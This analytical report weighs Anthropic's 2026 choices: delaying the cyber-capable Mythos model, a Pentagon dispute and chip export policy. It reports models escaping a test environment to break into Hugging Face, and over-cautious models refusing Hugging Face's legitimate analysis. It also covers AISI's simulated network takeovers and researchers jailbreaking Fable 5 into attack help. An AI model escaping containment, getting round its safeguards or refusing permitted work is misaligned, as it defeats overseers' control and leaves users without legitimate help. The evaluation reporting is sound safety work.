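| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic has Mythos-class models |
| 7 April | It announces Mythos Preview, for selected defenders only |
| 9 June | It releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved users |
| 12 June | The US government orders it to cut off foreign nationals; it suspends both models |
| 30 June | The government lifts the order |

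The plan was to give people who defend computer systems a head start. A model that can find a flaw can help the software's owner repair it, and the flaw stays repaired even after attackers get an equally good model. A software company can use a few extra months to fix particular lines of code, whereas with GPT-2 in 2019 the public could do little with that time except become more suspicious of what it read.

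Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. The maintainers of all three had fixed these flaws by the time of the announcement.

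For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can calculate from a document but that doesn't reveal its contents. Once a flaw is repaired, Anthropic can publish the document, and outsiders can recalculate the hash to check that the company had the details in April. This is a good way to verify a claim that would be dangerous to spell out, but outsiders can't judge how serious the flaws are until the documents are published.

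The three examples came from Anthropic's own use of the model. There is less evidence about what the partners fixed. Anthropic promised to report on this within 90 days, and Amodei wrote in October that many companies had secured their systems before such models became widely available. He gave no number and acknowledged that the effort could have gone better. Judging how much the delay reduced risk would require knowing how many serious flaws the partners repaired before June, and how many of those an attacker would have found with the models already on sale.

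### The British tests

The best independent evidence that Mythos Preview was dangerous comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that grew out of the 2023 taskforce. Its staff built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it called "The Last Ones", which runs from exploring the network to taking it over completely and which they estimated would take a human expert 20 hours.

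AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. It also solved 73 percent of a set of expert-level hacking problems, none of which any model could solve a year earlier.

In May, AISI published results for a newer version of the same model.

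| Model | Full takeovers in "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. Even if the two versions of Mythos were equally good, a gap this wide would appear by chance more than a third of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, an attack on industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts, which the April version had never done. The Decoder reported that XBOW, another outside tester, had also found the model strong at analysing source code.

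The simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones. Nobody was defending them, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers had already given it a way in. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended systems by itself, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The finding is still serious because many hospitals and small businesses are poorly defended. Critics who distrust the taskforce's ties to effective altruism may want a second opinion, but this kind of test depends less on the tester's judgement than a forecast does, because testers can directly observe whether the model took over the network.

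### Four explanations for the delay

Anthropic said that it withheld Claude Mythos because the model was dangerous. It may also have been short of computing power, wanted publicity, or been selling early access to its biggest customers. These explanations lead to somewhat different predictions.

| Explanation | What one would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Outside tests confirm the ability; public release waits for safeguards | AISI confirmed much of it; Fable 5 had new filters, though with weaknesses |
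| Scarce computing power | High prices, and rationing that continues after release | Both, but Anthropic also promised partners up to $100 million of free use |
| Marketing | Dramatic claims that fade when outsiders check them | Dramatic claims, many of which held up |
| Premium access | Large customers pay for a lasting advantage | Free credits at first, then a cheaper public version after two months |

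Scarce computing power is the most plausible of the three commercial explanations. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview, after the free credits ran out, at $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Fable 5 cost $10 and $50, so Anthropic had probably found a cheaper way to run a model of this class by June. Even then, Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reported that the company would include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge extra until it had more capacity.

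If Anthropic had only been short of computers, however, it could have sold Mythos Preview to anyone willing to pay the higher price. Instead, it offered the model free to people who maintain essential software, along with $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. A shortage of computers doesn't explain that choice, but it does mean that Anthropic gave up fewer sales, since it lacked the capacity to serve some customers anyway.

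The marketing explanation is harder to rule out, because a true claim can be good publicity, and few advertisements could match the news that a model is too powerful to sell. Anthropic also used the model in politics. In June, Amodei called for government power over releases in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and presented Mythos Preview as proof that AI had become strategically important. Unlike with GPT-2, outsiders soon found the model about as capable as its makers had claimed. The software developer Simon Willison, who has no evident stake in the company's success, wrote on the day of the announcement that the restriction "sounds necessary to me".

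As for premium access, several launch partners are large customers of Anthropic, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell its models through their clouds. These partners got early access that smaller competitors did not. But Anthropic gave the same access to open-source maintainers, who have little money, and within about two months anyone could use a filtered model of the same class for 40 percent of the price. Large companies would be unlikely to pay much for such a short advantage.

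Danger best explains whom Anthropic chose and what it did with the model, although the way the delay ended raises some doubt. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that in April the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Less than three months later it released a public version, saying that it had wanted to do so safely and "as soon as we could", according to Fortune (2026). On the day of the release, a researcher at AISI wrote that his team had needed only a few hours to get harmful answers out of Fable 5. With two more days of work, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack. The filters could probably stop casual misuse but not a skilled team, the kind of attacker a model like this helps most. If danger had been Anthropic's only concern, it would probably have waited longer.

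### Did Anthropic give up its lead?

In the reply that Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei wrote that releasing the model to everyone would have been "much more economically rational", and that Anthropic had probably given up much of a lead of several months.

The British results partly support him. By May, GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's April score on the network attack. If that is a fair measure, OpenAI was about three months behind in February and had largely caught up with the April model before Anthropic released anything of this class to the public. Anthropic had the newer version, which did better, but customers couldn't buy that either.

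Four months is too high an estimate of the delay, because a company needs time to test a new model and prepare it for customers whatever its safety policy. If that usually takes six weeks, the extra delay was about two and a half months. Anthropic could also keep using the model itself during the delay, so it gave up a lead in sales more than a lead in research. Its investors don't seem to have minded. They valued the company at $380 billion in February and, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, at $965 billion in May. Most of that rise must reflect fast-growing revenue, but it is hard to argue that holding back Mythos damaged the company.

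It is therefore credible that Anthropic lost sales, but not proven that it came out worse off overall. The delay was still a larger sacrifice than OpenAI made with GPT-2, because Anthropic had paying customers who would have bought the model at once and a close competitor ready to sell to them instead. Its leaders could see this when they decided, so the delay is better evidence of their motives than the delay of the first Claude in 2022.

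### The government's order

The US government caused the next interruption. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, it sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the only way to be sure of complying was to switch both models off for all customers.

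According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. SiliconANGLE (2026) mentioned the British researchers' jailbreak as a possible cause, but also cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Commerce Department had reacted to a jailbreak from Amazon. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) also says that Amazon and other companies had warned the department. Amazon sells Anthropic's models and was a Glasswing partner, so it had little commercial reason to get the models banned.

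According to Bove, Politico reported that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that Amodei resisted. Anthropic defended its safeguards, which may have been adequate. But Anthropic had held back one model in April because it considered the model too dangerous, and it was unwilling to hold back the successor when someone else thought it was dangerous. The suspension therefore can't count as one of Anthropic's sacrifices for safety.

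The order also cut off the cyber defenders Anthropic had meant to help. Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access to trusted cyber defenders (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). About 100 American organisations got it back, while Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June the department dropped its controls on both models, and access began to return the next day.

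In exchange, Anthropic agreed to proactively look for and deal with security risks in the models. It also promised to give federal agencies new models to test before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. A shared scale would make it harder for a company to dismiss a jailbreak as minor. But the largest companies would write a standard that smaller ones may later have to meet, which is how regulatory capture often begins.

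The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. From June, any American developer with a model this good at hacking had to expect that the government might step in, so voluntarily restricting such a model became weaker evidence of concern about safety.

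### OpenAI's version

OpenAI also restricted a model that September. It announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, and that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. Two days later it began to release a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. The restriction limited what customers could do with a finished model, unlike the training delays OpenAI announced that summer.

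OpenAI withheld one set of abilities and began selling the rest almost immediately, which is closer to what Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June than with Mythos Preview in April. This approach also gives up much less revenue, since few customers need a model that can break into networks. Anthropic moved in the same direction in October, when it expanded its scheme for security professionals to three levels of access, with fewer filters for those who qualify, and brought the Glasswing members into it.

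The comparison is evidence against the idea that only effective altruists restrict cyber abilities, because OpenAI has lost most of its ties to the movement and had lobbied against California's safety bills. It is weaker evidence about whether an indifferent company would have held back the whole of Mythos Preview in April, because by September OpenAI could copy Anthropic's example and a government had already taken two models off the market.

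## Anthropic's limits on military use

In late February 2026, about six weeks before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had set a deadline and told Anthropic how it would punish the company if it refused. Anthropic's leaders therefore knew much of the punishment they faced before they decided. This makes the case unusually useful for judging their motives.

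### The demand and the deadline

Judge Rita Lin set out the history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had earned a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's usage policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always ruled out the two disputed uses.

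In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording for three months. Meanwhile, on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

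Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

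Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He said the two threats were contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons because he considered current models too unreliable. He thought such weapons might one day be vital to national defence, and said the department had turned down an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable.

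The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department had "no interest" in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal, WFMD reported. This did not address Amodei's worry about surveillance that the law allows. But if Parnell was right about the department's intentions, the two limits would have prevented little that it planned to do. The two sides were arguing mostly about who should have the final say.

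### The blacklisting and the two court cases

President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business. In *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy called Hegseth's statement so broad that it could only be an attempt to destroy the company. Hours after Hegseth's announcement, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools.

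Hegseth made the designation formal in early March under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the department, 2–1, 25 September |
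| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |

Lin found that the department's only justification was a four-page memorandum, most of which it no longer defended. Its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. They relied instead on "trust", citing Anthropic's hostility in the press. She also noted that officials had kept negotiating after the blacklisting and had written "we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

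The second law covers the risk that someone may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the appeals judges in Washington held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. They said they had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

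Henderson's reading seems closer to the purpose of a law about sabotage. On the majority's reading, a supplier that openly refuses to sell a feature could pose the same legal risk as one that secretly disables it.

The ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work its contractors do for it, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The request was apparently still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it.

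### Did effective altruism shape the terms?

Hegseth accused Anthropic and Amodei of duplicity "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" in a post reproduced in *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Nguyen, 2026). He was saying that they used the movement's language as a cover, not that the movement wrote their contract terms. Trump instead called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company".

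The known link between effective altruism and these limits is Amodei, who negotiated the terms and has long-standing ties to the movement. In a January essay he warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism", which also worries many longtermists, so their ideas may well have influenced him. But people can object to warrantless surveillance or unreliable weapons without sharing those ideas.

Anthropic's supporters in court came from far outside the movement. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired senior officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047 and criticised its donors, joined another brief. Some may have cared only about government retaliation, but their support shows that people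 can side with Anthropic here without sharing its founders' views on AI risk.

### What rival suppliers accepted

Within hours, on the night of 27 February, Sam Altman announced an agreement to put OpenAI's models on the department's classified network. He said the agreement banned domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, which sounded much like what Anthropic had asked for.

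OpenAI's published wording was weaker. It allowed use for all lawful purposes and barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy already required human control. Within days, after criticism, OpenAI added a clause against deliberately using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. The clause brought OpenAI closer to Anthropic on surveillance, but the two companies still differed on weapons. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly already accepted "all lawful uses" for classified work.

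These deals are evidence of what a company less concerned about the two uses would have done. OpenAI publicly committed to limits and kept the department's business. If Anthropic had wanted only to look principled, it could have tried for similar wording, but the department may not have offered it the same terms, because by then it and the department had been quarrelling in public for weeks.

### What the refusal cost

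The contract was small, worth at most $100 million a year, or about 1.4 percent of Anthropic's revenue at the rate Amodei had given in October 2025. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reported from the company's share prospectus that its government contracts together brought in less than 1 percent of revenue.

The designation threatened much more, because many large companies do some work for the Pentagon. Anthropic told the appeals court that cancelled contracts might total hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. By October it said the blacklisting had cost it billions, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. A loss of $2 billion would be 20 times the most the department could have paid Anthropic in a year.

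Outsiders have no way to check that figure, and Anthropic has given customers and the court different impressions. It has an incentive to reassure customers and to emphasize to a judge the harm it has suffered. Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) told customers in March that the vast majority of them were unaffected, since the designation covered only work done directly under the department's contracts. The figure and this assurance could both be true, because a nervous customer may leave even if the designation doesn't apply to it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned that contractors relying on Claude faced legal risk and disruption unless Anthropic won.

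The table separates what Anthropic's leaders could have known when they refused, which bears on their motives, from what happened afterwards.

| | Known by 26 February | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contract | Up to $200 million at risk | The department cancelled it |
| Other customers | Hegseth had threatened to cut off anyone affiliated with the department | Anthropic claims billions in lost business |
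| Legal position | No American company had ever received the label | One win and one loss, with a rehearing request pending |
| Public reaction | Some sympathy was likely | Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the US |
| Investors | They had just valued the company at $380 billion | $965 billion in May; a share sale raised $81.3 billion in November |

Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* described the share sale as the largest in history. The sale shows that the blacklisting did not cripple the company, but it does not show that the refusal was profitable.

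The most likely benefit Anthropic could have foreseen was goodwill among its own engineers, who could easily find work elsewhere. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so its position evidently appealed to people it would like to hire. In his office's *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026), Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, claimed that "vast majorities of Americans" support the two limits. He was attacking the administration, so his claim is weak evidence of public opinion.

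Amodei and his colleagues may also have thought that Hegseth was bluffing. If they saw a one-in-four chance that he would carry out the threat, and expected to lose $2 billion if he did, their expected loss was $500 million, more than the whole contract was worth. To refuse for commercial reasons alone, they would have had to expect large commercial benefits from grateful engineers and app users. The refusal is therefore strong evidence that they cared about the limits. It is better evidence than the delay of Claude in 2022, when nobody had told them what they would lose by waiting.

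### Should a company set such limits?

Some conservatives object that elected officials, not companies, should decide how the military fights. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations when it "reserves control over lawful military uses" of something the military depends on. This worry is serious because a commander who relies on Claude needs to know that it will not refuse an order halfway through a mission, and a company's executives are not accountable to voters.

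Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. Lin agreed that the department could buy from anyone it liked. The objection is therefore a good argument for ending the contract, but a poor one for punishing Anthropic in its dealings with everyone else. It is also a reason for Congress to regulate both uses, so that the rules don't depend on which company wins a contract.

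Critics can also argue that the limits were too narrow to count as much of a stand. Anthropic had sought military work, boasted of being the first leading AI company on classified networks, and gave up most of its restrictions during the talks. Its statement listed operational planning among Claude's uses. According to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

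This record shows that Anthropic does not oppose military AI in general, though the company never claimed to. The narrowness of its limits makes its refusal more telling, because it had already conceded so much and could have saved the contract by conceding two more points. In November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms also forbade battlefield management and weapons development, which conflicts with the undisputed facts in Lin's order.

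It is much less clear whether the limits made anyone safer. They existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used Claude, so it would have had to trust the department to comply. The department also turned to its other suppliers, which had accepted terms that left it more of the decision about autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks.

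## Chip export controls and open-weight models

When Dario Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, he wrote that Anthropic had earlier given up "several hundred million dollars" in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic wants the US government to go further by keeping powerful chips out of China and requiring safety tests for the most capable models, including those anyone can download. Both policies would hold back companies that compete with Claude more directly than anything in California's bills would.

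### How Anthropic could gain

Anthropic sells access to Claude and never publishes its weights. When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough computers can run the model and sell access to it, so the price of access falls towards the cost of running the model. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that widespread use of open models could reduce profit margins at OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both then preparing to go public.

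Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models. In July 2026 a Chinese start-up, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which approached the performance of the best American models at a lower cost, according to Quartz. If Moonshot had fewer chips, its next model would probably be worse or come out later. Chip controls may also leave more chips for American buyers. The Trump administration seems to have had this in mind when it allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its best, on condition that American customers had enough.

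Safety tests could help Anthropic in another way. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its owner can add filters and still sell it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A developer that publishes weights can't rely on filters, because people who download the model can leave them out. The same test could therefore stop an open model and let an equally capable closed one through.

OpenAI and Google would also benefit from weaker Chinese competition, so chip controls give Anthropic no obvious advantage over its closest rivals. A company that cared only about profit could have kept quiet and left others to argue with Nvidia.

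### What Anthropic has asked for

In July 2026 some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and critics accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban. In a post that Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. He also argued that a ban would not stop terrorists or hostile governments, because they are unlikely to be among the legitimate American businesses it would apply to.

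He asked for three other things:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
- It should deter large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of someone else's.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should have to pass through safety testing before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

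The first request was not new, since Anthropic had called for strong export controls in 2025. Anthropic's *2028*, a paper published in May 2026, argues that America and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. According to The Decoder, the paper treats access to advanced chips as the critical bottleneck. Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will use superior AI for permanent military dominance or deep repression of its own people. Whether anyone publishes the weights makes no difference to either use.

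Amodei's denial is accurate as far as the public record shows, but it rules out less than it seems to. Mandatory testing protects people only if a dangerous model can fail, and failing would have much the same effect as a ban on that model. Amodei wrote that tests should be used to determine whether open models pose an increased risk, and that new training methods might make them safer. He didn't explain what an open model would have to do to pass.

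PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, summarised an earlier Axios report in which an anonymous source alleged that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies brought the administration a proposal to ban open-source models. The source apparently named no company, so this doesn't contradict Amodei, but it suggests that somebody in the industry wanted more than he says Anthropic did.

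### Nvidia's accusation

Nvidia made its best-known attack on Anthropic a year before this dispute. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quotes an Nvidia spokesperson as saying that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would stifle innovation and make AI less safe and less democratic. Anthropic replied that it stood by its support for export controls and that Amodei had advocated a national transparency standard that would also apply to Anthropic.

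Neither policy restricts publishing weights, so the evidence Nvidia offered in 2025 did not fully support the accusation. The accusation fits Anthropic's 2026 position better, because a testing requirement could keep an open model off the market.

Nvidia has at least as much money at stake. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, has valued China's AI market at $50 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Open models also help Nvidia sell chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) explained that many businesses run open models on their own machines or in regional data centres. Unlike Google and Amazon, those businesses don't design their own AI chips, so they are natural customers for Nvidia.

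Nvidia had more success than Anthropic in changing chip policy in early 2026. Huang personally lobbied President Trump to loosen the rules, and the administration approved H200 sales to China about a month after the two men met in December 2025. Huang may sincerely believe that sales to China serve America, but if lobbying for a profitable policy is evidence of capture, the charge applies to Nvidia too.

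### Who signed the letter

On 24 July 2026 Nvidia and 24 other organisations published an open letter urging Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models (Nvidia, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). By 3 August its list of signatories had grown to more than 270 (Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026).

| Company | Commercial interest | Position on the letter |
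|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells chips to anyone who runs a model | Led it |
| Meta | Has published the weights of its own models | Signed at once |
| Microsoft | Rents out computing for open and closed models | Signed at once |
| OpenAI and Google | Sell mostly closed models | Signed within days |
| Amazon | Rents out computing, and sells Claude | Signed by 3 August |
| Anthropic | Sells closed models | Declined |

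Anthropic's business model alone does not explain its refusal to sign, although David Sacks had accused leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". The early signatures did fit a purely commercial explanation. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that the three big names then missing, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had the most to gain from a crackdown. But OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend.

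The letter did not commit its signatories to publishing anything. OpenAI signed it, gained goodwill from developers and kept its best models closed. Anthropic could have done the same, and a company mainly concerned with its image probably would have. Amodei said he agreed with much of the letter but not with its claims that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers.

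Groups with effective altruist funding have sometimes asked for stricter rules than Anthropic has. The Center for AI Safety, a prominent Open Philanthropy grantee, helped write SB 1047, a California bill that also covered open models. Anthropic asked the state to weaken the bill, so the center was not simply following the company's lead on open models.

### What happens after a developer publishes the weights

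A company that runs its own model can guard against misuse by filtering questions and answers, banning accounts, and fixing a weakness for all its customers at once. Anthropic could identify the scientists whose biological research worried it in 2026 because they used Claude through its own service.

None of these safeguards work on a downloaded copy. The user can run it without filters or monitoring, and can train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developer can't take copies back if it later discovers a danger. Nvidia and the other signatories accept most of this, writing that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

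Supporters of open weights mainly reply that openness also improves security, because many more people can examine a model, find its weaknesses and build defences. They compare it to open-source software, which runs most of the internet. Amodei has called the comparison a "red herring", because programmers can read source code but nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its billions of weights. He is right that inspection reveals less, but outsiders with the weights can also run experiments that a closed developer might never allow.

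The signatories' case is strongest in cybersecurity. In July 2026 closed models from OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse records of the attack, over-cautious security safeguards led commercial closed models to refuse, so the company used open models that it could run itself.

Biology may be different from software, because a company can sometimes repair a software flaw within days, but a country needs much longer to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defence would take years even in the best case. A model may therefore be safe to publish for one purpose but dangerous for another.

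The signatories also warn that relying on a few closed models concentrates power and creates single points of failure. Anthropic's customers had experienced such a failure a month earlier, when a government order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for nearly three weeks, while anyone running a downloaded model could have kept working.

### How much danger openness adds

The most important question for policy is how much danger a release adds to what people can already do. This is called marginal risk, and it applies the idea of uplift to a release. A model that helps no more than one people can already download adds little danger, even if its answers look alarming.

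Neither the letter nor the main text of Amodei's reply gives a figure for this. The Boston trial of 153 novices didn't test open models, but it gives the sceptics some support, because an open model of similar ability probably wouldn't have helped the participants much more. It isn't safe to assume the same about a model as capable as Fable 5.

Much depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Kimi K3's release suggests that closed models had only a short lead by July 2026, and Amodei himself wrote that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* cites a 2.7 percent performance gap from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, but that figure compares the top American and Chinese models, not closed and open ones, and is hard to convert into a time lag.

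A short gap between closed and open models weakens the case for strict filters on closed ones. If an equally dangerous open model appears six months later, the filters have only delayed the danger by six months. The short gap strengthens the safety case for doing something about open models, which is presumably why Anthropic wants both kinds tested. It also makes any rule that slows open developers more commercially valuable to Anthropic.

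### Whether chip controls work

The United States banned sales of most advanced AI chips to China in 2022, before Anthropic released Claude. Miller writes in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* that officials expected leadership in AI and data centres to strengthen American power. The government therefore had its own reasons for the ban, whatever ties some officials had to donors.

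Huang argues that a complete ban would push China to build better chips, while sales would keep it dependent on American ones. Amodei replies that China will develop its own industry anyway, and that American chips would only help it in the meantime. In August 2026, Nvidia told investors that the Chinese government had restricted purchases of some H200 products that Washington had already licensed. This suggests that China does not want to depend on Nvidia, which gives Amodei's argument some support.

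China also lags far behind in the quantity of chips it makes. An analysis cited in Anthropic's paper put Huawei's total computing capacity in 2026 at 4 percent of Nvidia's. Chhabra (2025) said in Senate testimony in December 2025 that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and computing power, but meaningfully lagged only in computing power.

Yet Moonshot came close to the frontier. Some Chinese companies smuggled chips, and others legally rented computing power in foreign data centres. Miller cites estimates that renting supplies a fifth of the AI computing used by Chinese technology companies. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* puts the share of China's AI computing that comes through this loophole at two-fifths. Estimates this far apart are uncertain, but either share is large enough to weaken the ban.

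In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a 132-page rule to close several loopholes. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who supports the controls, explained its main parts to ChinaTalk:

1. Buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need a licence for advanced chips.
2. Companies with large numbers of chips can rent only a limited amount of computing to Chinese firms without a licence, equal to about 200 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands or more.
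3. Chinese designers need a licence to have advanced chips made at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

The cap on renting doesn't apply inside the United States, so Chinese companies could move their work from Malaysia to Virginia. If that gap were closed, American cloud companies would lose some business, possibly including Amazon and Google, which sell Claude, so Anthropic's position on closing it would be informative.

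The department credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Anthropic had argued for closing workarounds, but its agreement with the rule doesn't show that it shaped the text.

### What Anthropic gave up

In September 2025 Anthropic closed its services to companies more than 50 percent owned by firms from China or other unsupported regions, wherever those companies operated. An Anthropic executive acknowledged that it would lose some business to competitors, and The Decoder reported an estimated loss in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A loss of $300 million a year would be about 4 percent of Anthropic's revenue at the rate Amodei gave the following month, and three times the most Anthropic could have earned in a year from its Pentagon agreement.

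Anthropic expected this loss when it adopted the policy, so the decision is good evidence of conviction. But the policy also protected its business. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic warned that Chinese-controlled customers could use its models for distillation and then compete with American technology companies. The ban would make up for the loss if it stopped such competitors from taking 4 or 5 percent of Anthropic's sales.

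The ownership rule probably hasn't stopped many distillation attacks. In June 2026 Anthropic told the Senate that Alibaba had carried out the largest known distillation attack against it. Anthropic says such operations often use large numbers of fake accounts, and that it can often identify them only after they have copied a lot. Alibaba was one of the companies the rule could affect, so Anthropic may have lost legitimate business while still facing some of the attacks.

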